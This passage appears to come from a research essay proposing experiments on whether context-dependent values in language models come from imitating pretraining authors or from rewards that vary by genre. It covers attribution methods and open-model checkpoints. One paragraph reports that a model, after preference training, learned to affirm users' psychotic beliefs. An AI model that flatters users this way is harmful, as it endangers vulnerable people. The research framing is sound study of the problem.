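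The uniform reward is the same for A and B in every genre. The context-varying reward is higher for A in informal genres and higher for B in formal ones. The researchers use only three genres of each kind in reward training, then measure the log-odds gap between the two genres they held back. The context-varying reward is bound to produce a gap in the training genres because it was designed to, so the held-back genres test whether the model carries the difference over to new ones.

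The three-factor experiment could use a study of mathematical reasoning as a template. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models of 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of invented arithmetic problems. They controlled the context separately from the reasoning, so the same calculation could appear in a story about zoo animals or about schoolteachers. Their pretraining text already consisted of problems and solutions, which let them skip supervised fine-tuning and go straight to reinforcement learning. The three-factor experiment could do the same, which would rule out supervised fine-tuning as a cause of the result.

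In one of their experiments, half of the reinforcement learning problems used a context that was rare or absent in pretraining. The models failed to transfer their skills to this context when it made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining text, but at 1% they improved greatly, even on the hardest problems. This suggests that every genre in the three-factor experiment should be equally common in pretraining. Otherwise, finding no gap might only show that the model had never learned to handle the genre.

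The eight models also need to be the same size and be trained with the same amount of data and computation. Using the same number of examples doesn't equalize computation, because in reinforcement learning the model has to write its own answers. Zhang, Neubig and Yue estimate that a single problem with six attempts takes about as much computation as 20,000 tokens of ordinary training. Researchers could vary episode length by dividing 100,000 decisions into either 100,000 episodes of one decision or 20,000 episodes of five. Only one of the three factors affects pretraining, so researchers can pretrain two models and then train four versions of each. Running the whole experiment from five random starting points would take 10 pretraining runs and 40 reward-training runs.

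These are the most informative combinations:

| Is genre a clue to the author? | Reward | Decisions per episode | What a large gap on new genres would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Uniform | One or five | Imitation is enough to cause it |
| No | Context-varying | One or five | Context-varying reward is enough to cause it |
| No | Uniform | One | Short episodes can create it, if five decisions give a smaller gap |
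| Yes | Uniform | Five | Longer episodes alone don't remove it |

The earlier formulas give exact predictions if training reaches its optimum and prompts don't affect one another. If the context-varying reward gives the favoured option an advantage of β, the gap in the genres that reward training covers is 0 with neither cause, 1.72 with imitation alone, 2 with reward alone and 3.72 with both. In the two genres held back from reward training, the gap is 0 without imitation and 1.72 with it, whatever the reward. Real prompts affect one another, so any departure from these predictions in the held-back genres would help to show how far the effect of the reward had spread.

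### Length without joint scoring

In this experiment, the five decisions in a long episode should all belong to one genre, and the score should be the sum of five separate scores, so that only the length changes. Ordinary long tasks, such as running the simulated shop, also mix several kinds of writing and score them together. If training on them narrowed the gap between contexts, the cause could be the length, the mixture of contexts or the joint score.

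Further runs could add these changes one at a time. One set could draw the five decisions from different genres but still score them separately, and another could add a bonus for agreement between them. By the earlier derivation, only the bonus should narrow the gap. Researchers could also give the bonus without long episodes, by rewarding agreement between a forum post and an essay from separate conversations. If this narrows the gap just as much, longer episodes are unnecessary.

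The experiments by Kim and colleagues suggest that longer episodes can also make a model learn less. A model that learns little from the reward will keep the gap it had after pretraining and acquire little of the gap that a reward that varies with context would teach. Either result could be mistaken for an effect of episode length on consistency. The researchers should therefore also compare models that have reached the same average reward, even if one needed more training to get there.

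### When is one cause the main one?

Each explanation attributes context-dependence "mainly" to one source, but "mainly" is hard to interpret if the two causes strengthen each other. Suppose the experiment produced the following invented log-odds gaps on the held-out genres.

| | Uniform reward | Context-varying reward |
|---|---|---|
| Genre is no clue to the author | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Genre is a clue to the author | 1.2 | 3.0 |

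The authors alone add 1.0 to the gap, and the reward alone adds 0.8. If the effects added up, the model with both causes would have a gap of 2.0, but it has 3.0. The extra 1.0 appears only when both causes are present. This could happen if pretraining teaches the model to distinguish two kinds of author and the reward then teaches it different habits for each. The model could apply those habits in any genre where it recognises the kind of author.

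The authors' share therefore depends on whether we add them before or after the reward. Adding them first raises the gap from 0.2 to 1.2, a share of 1.0, while adding them second raises it from 1.0 to 3.0, a share of 2.0. The reward's share is 0.8 if it comes first and 1.8 if it comes second. Averaging the two orders, which game theorists call taking the Shapley value, gives 1.5 for the authors and 1.3 for the reward, for a total increase of 2.8. The authors account for 54% of that increase, which is weak support for saying it comes "mainly" from them.

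Other reasonable definitions give different answers. Pretraining comes first, so a researcher who compares checkpoints would attribute 1.0 of the gap to imitation of authors and 1.8 to the reward, and might conclude that the reward is the main cause. A developer who wants to reduce the gap would ask how much it shrinks when each cause is removed separately. Without the clue to the author, the gap falls from 3.0 to 1.0, and without the context-varying reward it falls to 1.2. Either change removes more than half of the gap, so by this test each cause is the main one.

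Researchers should choose a definition before they see the results. The average treats the two causes alike, but the effect of removing each one is more useful to a developer deciding what to change.

### What open models make possible now

Researchers can already study the timing in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developer has released the checkpoints and training data. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a write-up from a research training programme, measured the values of a 7-billion-parameter version after pretraining, after each of two rounds of supervised fine-tuning, after direct preference optimisation, and after reinforcement learning. Each of the test's 43,960 queries implicitly makes the model choose between two of 265 values. The ranking of values changed most in the second round of fine-tuning and in preference optimisation, and least in reinforcement learning. The team suspects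 that reinforcement learning changed little because its rewards came only from automatic checks. That fits the earlier derivation, in which a reward that does not depend on a value has no direct effect on it.

*Value Drifts* found that common preference datasets barely move a model's stances, which seems to conflict with the large change during preference optimisation, but the tests measure different things. In Olmo, values related to safety became stronger during fine-tuning and weaker during preference optimisation, and in many models the ranking on this test closely tracks how readily they refuse requests. The team therefore wrote a second version of the test that avoids provoking refusals, a precaution that studies of context also need.

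The Olmo measurements don't compare genres. But Trhlik and colleagues published their prompts and analysis code, so other researchers could run the same writing tasks on each checkpoint. The country experiment takes 126,000 prompts per model, or 630,000 for all five checkpoints. A gap that is present after pretraining and keeps its direction would support imitation, while a gap that first appears during fine-tuning would point to the example answers.

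Olmo is a poor test of context-varying reward because its reinforcement learning rewarded only checkable answers. It is also slightly below the minimum size of about 8 billion parameters that Trhlik and colleagues set. They chose a minimum because coherent preferences seem to appear only in sufficiently capable models.

A writing task also sets the tone, the audience and the point of view together, as Trhlik and colleagues note. Researchers could separate these by asking for a formal Reddit post or a chatty school essay. If the model's choice depends on the tone and not on the name of the site, they would need to compare it with what people write in that tone rather than with the opinions of Reddit's users.

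Open data also let researchers change the training. The Olmo team trained one copy of the model on a subset of its preference pairs and another on the same pairs with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. Training on the swapped pairs made the model safer and had a larger effect than training on the original pairs, apparently because strengthening values a model already has is easier than reversing them. Swapping the answers only for forum prompts would make the preferences vary with context without changing the text. Comparing a model trained on those pairs with one trained on the original pairs would show how much preference data alone can widen the gap.

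### Tracing a value to its training data

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular model behavior. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning with a method called TracIn. A training example gets a positive score if the parameter update it produces also improves the model's predictions on a set of test examples, and a negative score if the update makes them worse. TracIn adds up these effects over several checkpoints. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports that attribution can cover style as well as facts, and that its scores agreed strongly with the results of retraining models from scratch.

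Researchers could score training examples by how much each contributed to the log-odds gap. If forum threads and school essays from the pretraining text scored highest, that would support imitation, while high scores for post-training examples would count against it. However, values are especially hard to trace to training examples.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attribution methods could find the documents that had taught a model a fact. The researchers taught 4-billion-parameter models invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. One method, TRAK, found about 90% of those documents when one document taught each fact, but fewer than 10% when fifty did. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the test question reduced TRAK's success almost to zero.

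A model may learn to prefer one country to another from thousands of documents, so the repetition problem is likely to be severe. The resemblance problem could also bias the answer. Any forum post looks somewhat like a prompt for one, so a method that responds to surface resemblance would attribute the model's opinion to forum threads whether or not the model learned it from them. Plain word matching did well in these tests only because each invented fact came with distinctive words.

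Yu and colleagues found a partial remedy. Standard methods average their scores over a whole document, although only a few of its words teach the fact. They also give little weight to words the model already predicts confidently. Correcting both problems raised success by 35 to 72 percentage points. The gain may be smaller for values, because in the Olmo study, predictions from 1% of a dataset were similar to predictions from the whole dataset, which suggests the values were spread thinly throughout the data.

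*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* also raises the more basic objection that every behaviour has some most influential training example, so finding that example doesn't explain the behaviour. After preference optimisation, Olmo had learned to affirm users' psychotic beliefs. The training example with the highest influence score encouraged compliance, as expected, but the one with the lowest score encouraged refusal, and the scores don't explain why Olmo learned to comply rather than refuse.

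The team therefore tried to use the training data and the model as it was before training to predict how its values would change. The predictions were mostly better than chance, although the team calls the results somewhat inconclusive. The predictions were wrong for one dataset intended to teach harmlessness. Its preferred answers were safer than its rejected ones but less safe than what Olmo would have written on its own, and training on it made the model less safe.

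Prediction could still test the two explanations better than attribution. Researchers could make one forecast using only what people write in each genre and another using only the post-training data, then see which came closer to the gaps in genres they had not yet tested.

Another approach attributes behaviour to whole stages of training. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) estimate how a final model would have behaved without the updates from one stage. They checked the estimates against models retrained without that stage. The correlation was between 0.86 and 0.98 in a task about toxic comments, but between 0.55 and 0.84 in one about photographs of faces. Their bound on the error grows exponentially with the number of training steps that follow the stage, so pretraining is the hardest stage to assess. It is not yet known whether the method works for large models.

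Even an accurate estimate would show only what happens when a training stage is missing. In the invented example, removing the imitation of authors reduces the gap by 2.0 and removing the reward reduces it by 1.8, but removing both reduces it by only 2.8, less than the sum of 3.8. The method would miss this overlap because it estimates the effect of several training steps by adding up their separate effects. A useful comparison would also require training a new model on pretraining text that gives no clue to the author, rather than omitting pretraining altogether.

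### Would a small model's result hold for a large one?

The three-factor experiment needs several model sizes, to show whether the effects grow, shrink or change direction as models get larger. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, a model with 150 million parameters wrote its solutions as simple code after reinforcement learning. A model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on the same mixture, came to favour ordinary language, although that had been its rarest format. If the formats had been types of author with different values, the two models would have ended up with different values after the same training.

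Increasing a model's size could plausibly strengthen either cause. Larger models can infer an author from subtler clues, which helps them imitate, and they can distinguish more finely between situations that earn different rewards. The many significant shifts that Trhlik and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.6 are compatible with either explanation.

A frontier model also goes through far more reward training than a small experiment would include, on a much wider range of tasks, and its pretraining text may contain the output of earlier chatbots. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment at that scale and seldom have access to the intermediate checkpoints. The companies that train these models have the checkpoints, so they could run the same writing tasks after each stage of training and publish the log-odds gaps without releasing the model or its data.
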